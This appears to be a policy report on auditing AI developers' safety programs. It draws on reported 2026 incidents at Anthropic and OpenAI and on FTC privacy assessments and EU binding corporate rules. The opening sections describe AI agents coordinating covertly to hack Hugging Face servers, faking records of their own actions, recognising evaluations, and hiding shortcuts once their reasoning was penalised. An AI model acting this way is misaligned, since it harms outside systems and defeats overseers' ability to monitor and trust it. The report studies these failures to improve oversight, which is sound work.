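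Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests, then resumed them with new controls that it announced on 31 August (summarised in Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, 2026). It also changed its explanation of what had gone wrong. In July it had based claims about what the models believed during the break-ins on their written reasoning, but in September it admitted that those claims had been too strong. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the new account includes recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. An auditor who had accepted the July explanation might have approved the wrong fix.

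OpenAI's failure was larger, and the company had more chances to stop it. In July, agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test used an improvised message board to plan an attack on Hugging Face. About 700 took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Sabin reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

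The earliest known warning came from two employees. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report based on the employees' accounts and on emails its journalists saw. The later entries in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report.

| When | Warning | What OpenAI did |
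|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests | Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that models could launch on time |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
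| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed the software server that hosted the board | The security team closed some holes and rebuilt the server, and tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
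| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

OpenAI admits that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company found most of these signals itself, but it learned of the breach about a week late, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

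The alarm on 27 June worked, but the people who received it decided not to stop the test. An annual auditor who sampled alerts could have questioned that decision, but probably months too late. An internal team like the one the Accord now requires might have done better if it had connected the June alert with what colleagues saw in May. An embedded evaluator might have made the same connection. A checker would have needed access to executives' email or a reporting channel the employees trusted to find the employees' warning. European officials couldn't have demanded the emails in time because their enforcement powers didn't begin until 2 August.

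### Did OpenAI cross its own threshold?

In its framework, OpenAI says it will halt further development of any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model can reach that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts said the Hugging Face attack appeared to qualify.

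Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this view. But Johnson pointed out that another part of the definition requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether its models had met the threshold. It later said that it had locked away the weights of the research model that led the attack and delayed some training runs. Those steps resemble a halt, but they don't show whether OpenAI applied its threshold.

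The two sides had already disagreed about a lower threshold. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' intentions during internal use. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown it could.

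An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check who compared the model with the definition, when, and what they decided. If nobody did, the auditor could report that as a failure of process. But if the definition supports both answers, neither an auditor nor a regulator could settle the dispute by reading more records. Whoever has authority over the framework, currently OpenAI, would have to rewrite the definition.

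### Access and dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the attack. Three investigators spent six days at the company. Their work was limited to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs were adequate, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

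Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had limited the investigation to one week of data. He pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. His criticism of the scope is fair, but OpenAI was more open than his letter suggests. The formal scope began on 26 June, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

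Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

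*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also reports the employees' accounts. Korbak said the company gave its reason, the way Korbak had communicated with METR, only verbally. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

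The three wrote in a joint letter that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI might use the case to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI's limited November agreement with METR shows that the relationship did not end.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI punished people for helping an investigator or had good reasons that it can't disclose. Staff face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to talk to an auditor. An auditor could reduce it by agreeing in writing, before work starts, on who may share what. A regulator with the power to question both sides could examine the dismissals. METR depended on conversations with OpenAI researchers to understand the data, so even a mistaken belief that talking is dangerous could make future investigations less informative.

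### Changing the promise

A developer can also make its policy match its practice by changing the policy. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't implement the required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers continued. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

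That argument has some force, since a pause by one company would not stop its rivals from building a similar model. Critics reply that the point of the promise was to bind the company when keeping it was expensive. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November gave the decision as one reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

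A reviewer using the current policy could find full compliance where one using the 2025 policy would find a breach, as with the testing interval that Anthropic lengthened after missing a deadline. Readers can therefore learn little from a record of high compliance unless the reviewer also reports which commitments the company weakened, and whether it weakened them shortly before they would have restricted a release.

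The February revision also gave outsiders more to examine by introducing regular Risk Reports, which METR has since reviewed. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that Anthropic's oversight trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. METR published a review on 20 October that covered only the section on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, about two weeks before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems.

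### Models that recognise tests

The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it considered this possibility. Government testers face this problem as much as private ones do, because legal powers don't make a test more realistic.

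Checkers could rely more on a model's written reasoning, but that evidence can degrade too. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A checker who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded the model was improving. Google found the problem itself, but an outside auditor would probably have needed Google's training records to find it.

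Records of what a model did are usually better evidence than what it wrote about its intentions, but OpenAI's agents experimented with faking records of their own actions. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries. All the successful fakes it found were small and easy to spot, though it couldn't rule out better ones. An auditor who treats system logs as the strongest evidence should therefore keep a copy where the model can't reach it.

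Many of the transcripts from the attack were too long for the investigators to read in full, so METR had AI agents analyse them. The agents made mistakes, some of which METR took a while to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied in their analysis, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

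## Can an auditor find failures from documents and managers' statements?

No outsider has yet reported on an AI developer's safety program year after year, so nobody knows how often such reports would miss something serious. Outside assessments of privacy programs have a longer record. In 2011, Google and Facebook agreed in settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy regulator, to have outside firms assess their privacy programs for 20 years. Both companies received favourable reports for periods in which serious privacy failures occurred.

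### What the FTC ordered and what officials promised

The Google case concerned Buzz, a social network that exposed some Gmail users' contacts, and the Facebook case concerned information that users thought they had kept from outside apps. The orders became final in 2011 for Google and 2012 for Facebook. They required each company to run a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. Each company had to put its program in writing and fit the controls to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data.

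An outside assessor would report on the program early on and then every two years. According to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained some of Facebook's reports, each had to identify the company's controls and explain why they were appropriate and how they met or exceeded the protections in the order.

FTC officials described this as a demanding check. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies were "actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies. Jim Kohm, of the enforcement division, predicted an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said the FTC did not want an auditor who would just rubber-stamp a company's procedures. In a 2012 letter, the agency said Facebook's auditor would have to certify that the controls had adequately protected users' information throughout each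 two-year period.

Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, compared these promises with the redacted reports in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) and called the audits "woefully inadequate". Part of the trouble was the wording of the orders, which let a company argue that it had a program designed to address risks even if users still had little privacy. The FTC would then have to prove in court that the program was unreasonable, without any agreed standard of what was reasonable.

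### The seven points in Google's assessment

The accounting firm PwC assessed both companies. Gray reduces Google's assessments to seven points. The left-hand column below paraphrases these points, and the right-hand column applies each one to an AI developer that has promised to test every model for help with biological weapons.

| What the assessor confirmed about Google | The equivalent for the AI developer |
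|---|---|
| It has a comprehensive written privacy program | It has a written safety framework |
| Specific employees work on the program | It employs biology testers |
| It has a process for assessing privacy risks and works to reduce them | It has a process for assessing biological risks and works to reduce them |
| It has procedures to address the risks it identifies | It has a procedure for models that reach the threshold |
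| It monitors whether the program is effective | It reviews how well its testing works |
| It has contracts with outside firms that can protect privacy | Its testing contractors have agreed to security terms |
| It adjusts the program when its business changes | It updates the framework as its models change |

A developer that had skipped the biology test for one model could satisfy all seven points, because none of them concerns a particular model.

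The evidence behind the points was often thin. Gray mentions a published privacy policy, privacy training for some employees, and a form for managers to complete when privacy issues arose. Gray concedes that such a program might suit a small start-up, but Google had 30,000 employees and offices in 40 countries, and the assessor used one set of points for services as different as email, video and search. The public version of the 2012 assessment was 22 pages long. A later assessment excluded Motorola, a phone maker Google had bought, for more than a year after the purchase.

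Vladeck, a former official, later told MLex, "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently" (*FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, 2019).

### How an attestation can become circular

Google and Facebook met the requirement for an assessment by choosing an attestation, the kind of engagement that also produces SOC 2 reports. It worked roughly like this:

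1. Managers wrote assertions about the privacy program. These served as the criteria for judging it.
2. They listed the controls that supported each assertion. Facebook had nine assertions and 61 controls, as Facebook (2015) told the FTC.
3. The assessor looked for evidence that each control existed and worked.
4. The assessor gave an opinion on whether the controls were effective, measured against the program that the managers had described.

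The last step, like the first, depends on what management asserts. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* shows that PwC ended its favourable opinion on Facebook for 2015 to 2017 by stating that it was "based upon" the privacy program set out in management's assertion. If managers had left an important risk out of the assertions, PwC could have given an accurate opinion without considering that risk.

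Gray quotes a comparison of the process to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar. The certifier confirms that the company cleared the bar, but readers may never learn how high it was. Gizmodo names the security expert Alec Muffett as the source of the comparison.

Step three can also be weaker than it sounds, because the accounting standards PwC used require only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion. MLex reports that in practice this often means a written policy. Gray gives the example of a company whose policy requires strong passwords. One checker might confirm only that the policy exists, while a more demanding one would try to set up an account with a weak password to see whether the software enforces it.

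Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley law professor, had warned about this two years before Gray. Hoofnagle (2016) explains that accountants use "assessment" to mean a less intense evaluation than an audit. A longer abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments* adds that policymakers wrongly thought the two were equally rigorous, which let both the FTC and the companies promote assessments as an effective tool. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, also objected to FTC staff calling assessments audits in public.

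Whether an assessment is called an audit or an attestation matters less than who sets its criteria. Gray considers an attestation a type of audit, and thinks one with sufficiently detailed criteria would closely resemble the examination officials had promised. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, had already published such criteria in a detailed set of privacy principles with examples of controls, but only recommended that assessors use it. Google and Facebook used their own lists and still met the FTC orders' requirement to follow generally accepted standards. The FTC could have prevented this by naming the criteria in its orders.

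### A warning that disappeared

PwC did find a weakness in its first report on Facebook, in 2013. Facebook gave phone makers access to users' data so they could build Facebook features into their devices. PwC tested the arrangements with Microsoft and with Research in Motion, which made the BlackBerry. PwC found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether these companies followed its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018).

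Facebook responded by changing the control. The original control required evidence that Facebook checked the manufacturers' compliance. For the next two assessments, Facebook replaced it with one that required manufacturers to agree to its data use policy. PwC tested the new control and found no exceptions. MLex takes this account from a letter Facebook sent to Senator Ron Wyden in October 2018.

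PwC had used ordinary methods to find a real problem, so the failure came mostly after the test. Facebook could replace a control it had failed with an easier one, and the FTC, which had received the 2013 report, let the change stand. The public couldn't object because the FTC left PwC's remark out of the version it released in June 2018, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*. An auditor of an AI developer should therefore report controls that have been removed or become easier to pass, as well as changes to the framework.

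### Why PwC's report missed Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, obtained data on more than 80 million Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, according to CBS News, but did not tell the affected users at the time. Sixteen months later, PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough throughout the period from February 2015 to February 2017 to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

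#### What Facebook may not have told PwC

It is still unclear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. The FTC had completely blacked out more than half of the public version of the report, and journalists couldn't tell from what remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). If Facebook said nothing, PwC was relying on the people it was checking to disclose problems. If Facebook told PwC, the assessors must have decided that the incident didn't change their opinion, and they should have explained why.

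An assessor can guard against managers withholding incidents by asking them to sign a complete list of those they know about, then comparing it with internal complaints and security files. A manager who omits one would be making a false statement, not just failing to volunteer information.

#### What nobody asked PwC to examine

Facebook's assertions covered sharing with outside developers. A shareholders' lawsuit, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Consolidated Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2018), quotes one stating that Facebook would not disclose users' information to developers without their "explicit or implicit authorization". The word "implicit" would let a company argue that users had authorised sharing by leaving a default setting on.

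Nothing in the public text suggests the criteria required PwC to trace where users' data went or to report known breaches. Gray found no map of data flows and no discussion of earlier violations in the unredacted parts of the Google and Facebook assessments. Without a map, an assessor would struggle to notice that data had left by a route the managers hadn't listed.

When the FTC tried to find out what PwC had checked in its assessments of Facebook, much of the answer came from Facebook. The agency's follow-up letters to Facebook in 2015 and 2017 concentrated on companies that Facebook had bought. In 2015, the FTC wanted PwC to verify in detail how far the assessment covered them. PwC replied through Facebook, its client, that independently run affiliates were outside the assessment except where they used Facebook's products and controls. In 2017, Facebook answered similar questions, and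 PwC wrote that it had read the reply and that the reply matched its report's description of the controls.

#### What PwC apparently did not test

Facebook relied on developers to keep the promises they made when they joined its platform. It had a contractual right to audit them, but Gray cites a former manager, Sandy Parakilas, who tried unsuccessfully in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use that right. An assessor could have asked how many developers Facebook had audited and what happened to those that broke the rules. After December 2015, an assessor who knew about Cambridge Analytica could also have asked for proof that the firm had deleted the data. The unredacted text does not show PwC doing either, though the redacted text might.

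Much of the collection took place in 2014, before the period in this report. PwC's previous report, which covered that year, was also favourable.

### Failures that only a test would reveal

A later fault at Facebook shows more clearly what documents can miss. In April 2018, Facebook began cutting off an app's access to new private information about anyone who had not used the app for 90 days. It described the limit in its settings pages, help centre and data policy. But the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* explains that a gap in the software still let an app request data about a lapsed user through a friend who was using the app.

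A reviewer reading Facebook's policies would have found them consistent with each other. Even a simple technical test might have missed the fault, because the direct route was blocked and a tester had to think of the indirect one. PwC assessed Facebook's safeguards again in early 2019. A Facebook engineer noticed the fault in June 2020, more than two years after the launch, and Facebook notified the FTC that month.

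The table sets this fault beside the other failures.

| Failure | How it came to light | A test that could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Google bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser | A Stanford researcher found it, and The Wall Street Journal reported it in 2012 | Visit websites with the settings on and record which tracking files appear |
| Facebook barely monitored how phone makers used its data | PwC warned the FTC in 2013, and the public learned of it in 2018 | Check what a manufacturer's software could retrieve about users who had refused sharing |
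| Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data | Journalists reported it in 2015, and in far more detail in 2018 | Audit a sample of developers who had collected unusually large amounts of data |
| Apps kept access to lapsed users' data | A Facebook engineer found it in 2020 | Request a lapsed user's data through a friend's account |

Google's first assessment covered the period of the Safari bypass, but Gray found no mention of the bypass in the public version. PwC concluded that Google had a comprehensive privacy program, which may well have been true. Google had the policies, staff and procedures on the list while some of its code did something users had tried to prevent.

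Four known failures are too few to estimate how often assessors missed problems, and assessors may have prompted repairs that never became public. But in three of the four, the people who found the problem had looked at what the software or the data's recipients were doing. Choffnes, Hartzog and colleagues (2023), in *A Scientific Approach to Tech Accountability*, want academics to do this regularly by collecting companies' privacy statements and measuring their systems' behaviour. When some of the group tried this on Amazon's smart speakers, they found discrepancies between the privacy statements and the measured behaviour.

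Outsiders can do much less of this with frontier AI, so researchers and reporters are even less likely to correct an auditor who has only documents than they were to correct PwC.

### The FTC rewrites its orders

In June 2018, a federal appeals court gave the FTC a legal reason to change its approach. LabMD, a medical laboratory in Atlanta, had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients after a manager installed file-sharing software on a work computer. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a reasonably designed security program, in wording much like that of the Google and Facebook orders. The court threw out the order because it demanded a complete overhaul without specifying what LabMD had to do, so a judge asked to punish LabMD for violating the order would have had to invent the standard.

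The ruling concerned the company's duties, but the FTC also rewrote its rules for assessors. In January 2020, Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained that new data security orders specified particular safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. The orders also required assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions and keep their documents available for the FTC.

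Facebook's new order, which took effect in April 2020 as part of a settlement that included a $5 billion penalty, went further than most.

| Subject | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The assessor could base the opinion on managers' assertions | The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and can't rely primarily on managers' assertions |
| Findings | A description of the controls and an opinion on whether they worked | Also any gaps or weaknesses, and the evidence examined |
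| Working papers | Facebook had to keep the material behind each assessment | The assessor must also keep it and give it to the FTC on request |
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chose, subject to FTC approval | Facebook still chooses, but the FTC can also remove the assessor |
| Board of directors | No specific role | Independent directors review the reports and meet the assessor every quarter |

The rules on evidence and findings are the most important for keeping an assessor from relying on the company's own account. They require the assessor to identify gaps rather than just confirm that the listed controls exist, and to collect evidence beyond managers' statements. FTC approval of the assessor had done little by itself, since the agency had also approved PwC.

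Some of these ideas were already available. Gray points to a 2014 order against a car lender that gave FTC staff access to an outside monitor's staff and working papers. In a 2017 case, the FTC accused the savings company Upromise of submitting assessments that were too narrow, and won the right to approve their scope and design in advance. The agency could have put similar terms in the original Google and Facebook orders. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, blamed the weak oversight on a lack of money, telling the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do it "on the cheap".

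### What Protiviti found

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering the six months to April 2021. Its report was more than 230 pages, compared with 54 for PwC's report on 2015 to 2017. Protiviti said it had not relied on managers' assertions and had based its evaluation on principles from NIST, so the criteria no longer came entirely from Facebook.

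Protiviti praised the structure of Facebook's privacy program as "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but found "gaps and weaknesses" that required substantial additional work (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*). In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, lists three areas for improvement: the central privacy team needed to be a more effective independent overseer, staff needed to document risks and controls more consistently, and the company needed to automate more of its safeguards.

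This is some evidence that a deeper mandate works. When the FTC accused the company in 2023 of not fully complying with the new order, it cited the gaps and weaknesses Protiviti had found. Under the old order, the FTC had opened its main investigations after press reports.

But the mandate can't be given all the credit, because Facebook also had a new assessor and had rebuilt its program from scratch after a record penalty. Any large program would have gaps after six months, and the order required Protiviti to name them. PwC's first report, written under the weaker rules, had also identified a weakness. Nobody has tried a fairer test, in which two firms examine the same program in the same year, one under each mandate.

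Even a perfect list of gaps wouldn't show that users had become safer. The company, by then renamed Meta, argued in a filing to the FTC that it had addressed every finding from 2021. Meta (2024) also described the 2023 assessment as affirming the program's design and continued growth. Meta may have repaired the program, or the assessor may have become easier to satisfy.

### What the redactions hide

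The public can't tell which of these explanations is right because the details are missing. Swift's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (2021) reports that the released version omits what the gaps were, how many documents Protiviti reviewed and how many people it interviewed. Poor control over outside apps was the weakness behind Cambridge Analytica, but Protiviti's method for testing whether those apps could do only what Facebook's rules allowed is blacked out.

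Readers therefore can't tell whether the worst gap was an incomplete form or a way for strangers to obtain private messages. Both sides have exploited this ambiguity. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023), the FTC alleged in 2023 that the seriousness and "sheer number" of the gaps posed substantial risks to the public. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) quotes the same report's praise and insists that the company was complying with the order. The FTC supported its case with more than a thousand numbered findings, but removed nearly everything between the third and the 1,068th before publishing them.

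Swift attributes the extent of the redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that makes it hard for an agency to release business information a company treats as confidential. Meta said the redactions were standard practice and protected confidential commercial information.

Even if the details of biological tests stay secret, an AI audit law could require auditors to publish how many interviews they held, what share of releases they examined and how many controls failed, and to classify each gap by how serious it is. Meta's August 2026 settlement over its services for young people is a step in this direction because it requires the outside auditor to publish summaries of its findings, according to Protiviti (2026).

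### Do privacy programs change what companies do?

Scholars disagree about whether these programs change a company's behaviour or mainly its paperwork. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan made the more hopeful case in a 2011 article and in their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. These officers said they went beyond legal checklists, got involved during product design, and used the threat of FTC action to win arguments inside their companies. Vague FTC standards could even help, because a company that can't be sure what will satisfy a regulator has a reason to give its privacy experts more influence.

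IAPP (2018) gives the FTC similar credit for shaping the privacy profession, although it also sees growing evidence that the orders create "box-checking exercises".

Ari Waldman, a law professor, interviewed engineers as well as privacy staff for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). Waldman reported that many engineers had little contact with their company's privacy team, thought of privacy mainly as data security, and made design decisions without that team's involvement. Waldman later described much privacy compliance as symbolic, with companies accumulating policies, training and assessments that look like obedience to the law but do little to protect users.

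Waldman borrowed this idea from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American employers' responses to civil rights law. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, and that judges gradually accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked. Her evidence is not about privacy, but something similar nearly happened at the FTC. In a 2015 case against the identity-protection company LifeLock, one commissioner argued in dissent that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. If the FTC had adopted that view, a favourable assessment could have protected a company from the regulator it was meant to inform.

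Both sides' evidence about privacy comes mainly from interviews, and who was interviewed helps explain the disagreement. Leading privacy officers know which arguments they won, but may overestimate how far their influence reaches. Engineers know what happened on their own team, though a privacy officer may have changed a product before they began work on it without their realising. Bamberger and Mulligan show convincingly that privacy programs give their staff real power at some companies. They don't show that this is typical, and Waldman's interviews are a good reason not to assume it.

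The Facebook reports do not settle the dispute. Protiviti found that the company had "in effect, created a new Privacy Program", with redesigned safeguards and compliance documents. Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Swift that Facebook had made its service more manageable for users but had not fundamentally changed its collection of data about them.

An auditor could look for decisions in which the company gave something up for safety, such as launches that the safety team delayed, models that staff retrained after a bad result on a biology test, and requests for exceptions that managers refused. The auditor should ask both the head of safety and the engineers who wanted to launch what happened in each case. If the program has never delayed or changed anything, the company might be unusually careful, but the auditor would need strong test results before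 accepting that explanation.

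## What regulators checked when they approved binding corporate rules

The FTC ordered Google and Facebook to run privacy programs and left outside firms to judge the programs. The work of European data protection authorities is closer to what an AI regulator would do if it had to approve a safety framework. They read a company's own rules before the company may rely on them, and can withhold approval until the company rewrites them. The company then runs the program itself.

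The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending personal data to countries whose laws the EU hasn't recognised as protective enough. A multinational group with approved binding corporate rules (BCRs) may send data to its own companies in those countries. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities coordinate their work, keeps a public register called *Binding Corporate Rules*, which has 253 entries, including Airbus and ABN AMRO. The number of groups is smaller because some appear twice. Accenture, for example, has one set of rules for data it uses for its own purposes and another for data it handles for clients.

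### How a group gets approval

One national authority leads the review. The corporate group applying for approval proposes which one and gives reasons, such as the location of its European headquarters. That authority can decline, and the others can object or pass the application to a less busy authority. The group therefore has some influence over who examines it, but less than Google and Facebook had when they hired PwC.

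The current procedure, which the EDPB (2025) adopted in March 2025, has five main steps:

1. The lead authority comments on the draft rules and sends them back until it is satisfied.
2. One or two other authorities review the revised draft. There are always two if data will leave from 14 or more countries.
3. All the authorities receive the draft and have up to a month to comment.
4. The lead authority sends its draft decision to the EDPB, which gives an opinion.
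5. The lead authority approves the rules, after any changes the opinion requires.

The reviewers can send the draft back several times. If they still disagree after three rounds of comments in the third step, they can meet to agree on what to demand. The team that drafts the opinion includes an authority that took no part in the second step, so that someone on the team is new to the rules. The opinion isn't binding, but if the lead authority refuses to follow it, the others can ask the EDPB for a binding decision.

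This process gives a company's rules more scrutiny than a single official could, but an overworked authority can let them through unread, because the EDPB treats silence as agreement in the second and third steps. Even when no authority objects, only two or three may have read the rules carefully.

The EDPB acknowledges that the time needed may deter some applicants. Choosing the lead authority should take about a month, and each of the next two rounds of outside comments can take another. The GDPR then gives the EDPB eight weeks to issue its opinion, with a possible six-week extension. These steps add up to about five months if every authority uses its full time once, without extensions. That total excludes the company's redrafting, any further rounds, and the lead authority's own review, which has no deadline.

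The public can see the outcome of the approval process. The EDPB's *Approval of the Controller Binding Corporate Rules of the Ellucian Group* (2022), for example, pairs the Irish authority's decision of 27 September 2022 with the EDPB opinion that preceded it. Outsiders can learn who approved the rules and when, which is more than anyone can learn about some safety reviews inside AI companies.

### What the authorities read

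Article 47 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 47 GDPR Binding corporate rules*, requires binding corporate rules to be legally binding and "enforced by every member concerned" of the corporate group. Lawyers can settle whether a rule is binding by reading it, but whether a company enforces it depends on what its managers do.

Regulators may have little conduct to examine when they approve the rules, because a new applicant has no record of following them. The group submits a draft of the agreement that will bind its companies, and its directors sign the final version only after approval.

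The EDPB's *Recommendations 1/2022 on the Application for Approval* (2023) sets out the detailed requirements for data that a group uses for its own purposes. The table separates what a group can show in writing from what an authority would have to find out by other means.

| Requirement | What the group can show in writing | What depends on its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The rules bind companies and staff | A draft agreement, and employment terms with sanctions | Whether managers punish people who break the rules |
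| The rules say which data they cover | A list of types of data, purposes and destination countries | Whether data also goes somewhere else |
| Staff receive training | Course materials and a timetable | Whether the right people attend and understand |
| People can complain | A contact point and a promise to reply within a month, or three in difficult cases | How many complaints arrive and how fairly staff handle them |
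| The group audits itself | How often audits happen, who plans them and what they cover | What the auditors find and whether anyone fixes it |
| A European company in the group can pay compensation | A confirmation that it has enough money or other arrangements | Whether it would have enough after a large failure |
| The group checks foreign laws before sending data | A commitment to assess them and keep records | How good each assessment is, and whether transfers stop after a bad one |

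Training is a partial exception. The group must develop its training program and materials before approval, and the authorities may ask for examples. On the application form, the group must also explain how it puts its rules into practice, including whether it tests employees on them and how its network of privacy officers works. These questions push a company to think about practice, but the answers are still documents and managers' statements, which are also the two weakest kinds of evidence for an AI safety program.

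The EDPB requires a group's list of transfers to cover every transfer or set of transfers, though not in much detail. An authority can ask the group to explain a vague entry, but it can't tell from the list alone whether any transfers are missing. An AI developer's register of models has the same weakness.

### What approval doesn't cover

According to the EDPB, approval confirms that the rules contain what Article 47 requires, but it "does not include an assessment of whether each processing is in line" with the GDPR and the rules themselves. Before a French company sends personnel files to a sister company in India, for example, it must check that it has a lawful reason. It must also consider whether Indian law would stop the recipient from keeping the group's promises and, if so, add protections such as encryption. The authorities don't assess those extra protections when they approve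 the rules.

A board-level representative has to sign an acknowledgement of these limits as part of the application, so the company can't easily claim later that it misunderstood them. Its customers sign no such acknowledgement, and may well take "approved by the data protection authority" to mean that an official has checked what happens to their data.

### After approval

The group mainly inspects itself. It must carry out regular audits, how often depending on the risk to the people whose data it holds, and extra ones if there are signs of a breach. Its own staff may do the audits if the group guarantees their independence. One audit needn't cover everything, but over time the auditors must check every part of the rules at each company, including whether managers made earlier corrections. *Get Ready to Update Your Binding Corporate Rules*, a guide for clients by the law firm McDermott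 Will & Emery, says the 2023 recommendations require much more detail about these audits than before.

The audit results go to the group's privacy officer and to the board of the European company that bears legal responsibility. Authorities can see them only if they ask.

Once a year, the group tells the lead authority what has changed in its rules or its list of companies, or confirms that nothing has. It also confirms again that it could pay compensation. The EDPB doesn't require the update to include audit findings or the number of complaints, so a group whose audits went badly could file a complete and accurate update without mentioning them. Authorities would still hear about some failures, because the group must report a personal data breach, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

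The requirements for changes are better designed. If a change might weaken protection or significantly affect the rules, the group must tell the authorities beforehand, and they consider whether it needs a new approval. Facebook had no such duty when it replaced the control on phone makers after failing it. But the group decides which of its changes might weaken protection, so it could describe an easier control as a clarification and not report it until the annual update.

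#### The right to inspect

The authorities have strong formal powers to inspect. Every company in the group must agree to audits and inspections, on site if necessary, and must obey the authorities' decisions about the rules. The group can't limit inspections to business hours or withhold information because it is a business secret. These powers go further than the AI Office's, which mainly cover documents and models.

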